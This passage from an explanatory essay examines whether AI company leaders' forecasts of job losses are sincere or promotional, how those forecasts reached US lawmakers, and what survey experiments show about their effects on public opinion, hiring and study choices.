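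OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, but they sent opposite messages in the week of Olah's speech, when Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level jobs. Marketing motives can't be used to tell which company is being honest, because they explain both forecasts equally well. A critic can call Anthropic's pessimism a boast about its product and OpenAI's optimism reassurance for buyers.

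Anthropic does better on publishing unwelcome data. McCrory's finding that AI had not significantly affected the labor market undercut his own chief executive, and Lichtenberg called it a "data-driven rebuttal". A company that wanted to seem able to replace everyone would have a reason to bury that result. But it also reassures legislators who might otherwise tax AI, so it hurt only some of the company's interests. METR's review is clearer evidence because it found that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research, when a company bent on hype would be more likely to overstate it.

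Anthropic's record on binding rules is mixed. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang accuses AI leaders who warn of catastrophe of really wanting to be "relieved of the laws we do have". The accusation is partly true of antitrust law, since Amodei has asked the government to make it easier for rival labs to discuss safety. But he also wants new laws that would let the government block the release of his own company's models. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices.

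On jobs, Anthropic has become less specific about what it would pay. In May 2025, Amodei suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and said it was "obviously" not in his economic interest. At Anthropic's recent pace of revenue, the tax would cost the company about $2 billion a year if all its revenue counted. A year later, the company discussed taxes on AI only for the most severe scenario in its policy framework, and proposed no rate. Even the original proposal had some promotional value. Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars, but to raise $1 trillion in one year, AI companies would need revenue of $33 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year.

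Anthropic's commitments include $200 million for research and a planned 5 percent of its shares. They show that the company is willing to give up some of its wealth. They are weaker evidence that Amodei believes his forecast, because the shares will cost the company's other owners the same whether or not mass unemployment arrives.

### Where the forecasts reached lawmakers

Amodei's forecast most clearly influenced Senators Hawley and Warner's bill on reporting AI-related layoffs. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), quotes Hawley as saying that "experts project AI could drive unemployment up to 10-20%" within five years. The range and time limit match Amodei's, but Hawley attributed them to "experts" rather than to one company's chief executive. Someone who read only the announcement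 could not know that the figure came from a person who sells AI, or that it was not based on a published model.

Hawley and Warner's bill would require employers to report jobs lost to AI because nobody knows how many there are. That is a good reason to collect data even if the forecast is wrong and the true number is small. The forecast helped make the subject urgent, but a law that spent money in proportion to it, such as one creating a relief fund large enough for 20 percent unemployment, would need much better evidence.

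Warner has other reasons for concern. At a conference in April 2026, he called AI's rapid progress a "hair on fire" moment and said that chief executives were publicly playing down the job cuts they were considering (Semafor, *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts*, 2026). If he is right, employers have information about possible job cuts that developers' forecasts can't provide.

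Senator Bernie Sanders has quoted Amodei's forecast too. In October 2025, his committee staff published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. The staff based the figure on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each occupation's work technology could do. Those estimates are not special evidence of what employers will decide, so the figure is no more independent than an executive's forecast, and it is considerably harder to hold anyone accountable for it.

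Economists have since given legislators a more independent reason to prepare. *Newsday* reported in July 2026 that hundreds had signed an open letter saying institutions "must act now" on AI's effects, including possible "large-scale job displacement". Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, but the letter came from Stanford's digital economy lab. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has long doubted AI's effect on productivity, told *AI & Tech Brief* that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, 2026).

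Acemoglu's estimate is more credible because he doesn't sell AI and has often criticized exaggerated claims about it. It is also much milder than Amodei's forecast. In the earlier example, displacing a tenth of workers evenly over ten years added one percentage point or less to unemployment. The economists LeCun wants people to listen to therefore support preparing for displacement, but Acemoglu's figure doesn't justify expecting unemployment of 10 to 20 percent.

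### Whether forecasts change people's views on policy

Survey experiments suggest that general warnings only weakly affect public opinion. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI could cause widespread job loss by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts taken together made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change support for job retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. An earlier date was no more effective than a later one. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable.

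Menon and Zhang varied the date of the forecast but not who made it. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people believe a chief executive less than an economist, as would be expected if they saw the warnings as marketing.

A larger experiment found a stronger but short-lived effect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a pessimistic statement, in which an imaginary politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Among those who read none, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. A follow-up survey of 2,991 participants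 about two months later found no remaining differences in policy views.

The effects were probably weak partly because most people were already worried. About two thirds of those who read no statement expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Information can also affect people differently. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on automation and jobs, their concern fell on average, but the effect on their policy preferences depended on their prior beliefs.

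Personal risk may affect people's policy views more than national forecasts do. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that workers' estimates of their own risk of losing a job to automation affect their policy preferences and their plans at work. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment in which workers watched videos of a language model doing their own occupation's main tasks. The videos changed support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A developer that wants to inform voters would therefore probably achieve more by publishing what its models can do in each occupation than by repeating a national figure.

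### Whether forecasts change hiring and study choices

Workers fear AI more than the employment data so far justify. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 25,000 US workers, conducted between December 2024 and March 2026. The average worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing a job to AI within two years. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations.

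Executives' warnings may explain some of this fear, but personal experience seems to matter too. People who used AI at work put their risk at 25 percent, compared with 18 percent for those who didn't. Even among people in similar occupations, each additional ten hours of weekly use was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher. Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers learn what AI can do by using it. That can't explain the 18 percent estimate among people who don't use AI at work. They may have picked up their fears from the news, including developers' forecasts, but the survey didn't test that.

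LeCun worries most about teenagers. He says some high school students have become depressed after reading that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo found no research on how job-loss warnings affect high school students. In a Gallup poll Angelo cites, 31 percent of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22 percent a year before. A ZipRecruiter study found new graduates considering the trades, freelance work and starting a business instead of full-time jobs. Neither result separates the effect of executives' forecasts from the effects of a weak market for junior staff and young people's own use of AI.

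In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Radiologists have since adopted AI widely, and their number has grown. Huang claims that the prediction scared people away from the profession, contributed to a shortage and "did harm" (Fortune, 2026). A survey of Canadian medical students that Bo Gong and colleagues published in 2019 gives some support to the first claim. About one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said that worry about AI had put them off. But the number of training places limits how many people can become radiologists, so a drop in applicants doesn't necessarily cause a shortage.

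Warnings could also reduce hiring before AI can do the work. In the experiment with managers, the video about displacement reduced their plans to hire by 0.2 standard deviations, even though it also made them less interested in AI. They may have expected a weaker economy or wanted to avoid hiring people they would later have to let go. The survey measured only intentions, but if employers acted on them, a forecast of fewer entry-level jobs could help cause the losses it predicted. Economists might then mistake the fall in hiring for an effect of automation.

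### How a warning can be both sincere and profitable

A person who believes that AI will soon do most office work has good reason both to start an AI company and to warn the public. Investors who share that belief are more likely to fund the company. The people who run AI companies will therefore tend to hold the belief sincerely and to profit when others adopt it. Critics may be right that Amodei's warnings help Anthropic sell Claude, even if he did not invent them for that purpose.

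Sincere people can still be wrong, particularly if their colleagues share their expectations and the value of their stock depends on those expectations. Even if Amodei is sincere, he has no special expertise in how employers, customers and governments will respond to AI.

A self-interested warning is still evidence, though weaker than a disinterested one. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that mass job loss is coming. An independent adviser would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were coming and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The adviser's warning should raise the legislator's estimate to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 69 percent. A developer that gains from sounding powerful might warn 90 percent of the time if job loss were coming and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise the estimate only to 27 percent.

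The developer could make its warning more informative by giving the legislator test results to check, such as results on the tasks of a particular occupation. An outside evaluator could repeat those tests, and the results would be just as useful even if the developer had published them to attract customers.
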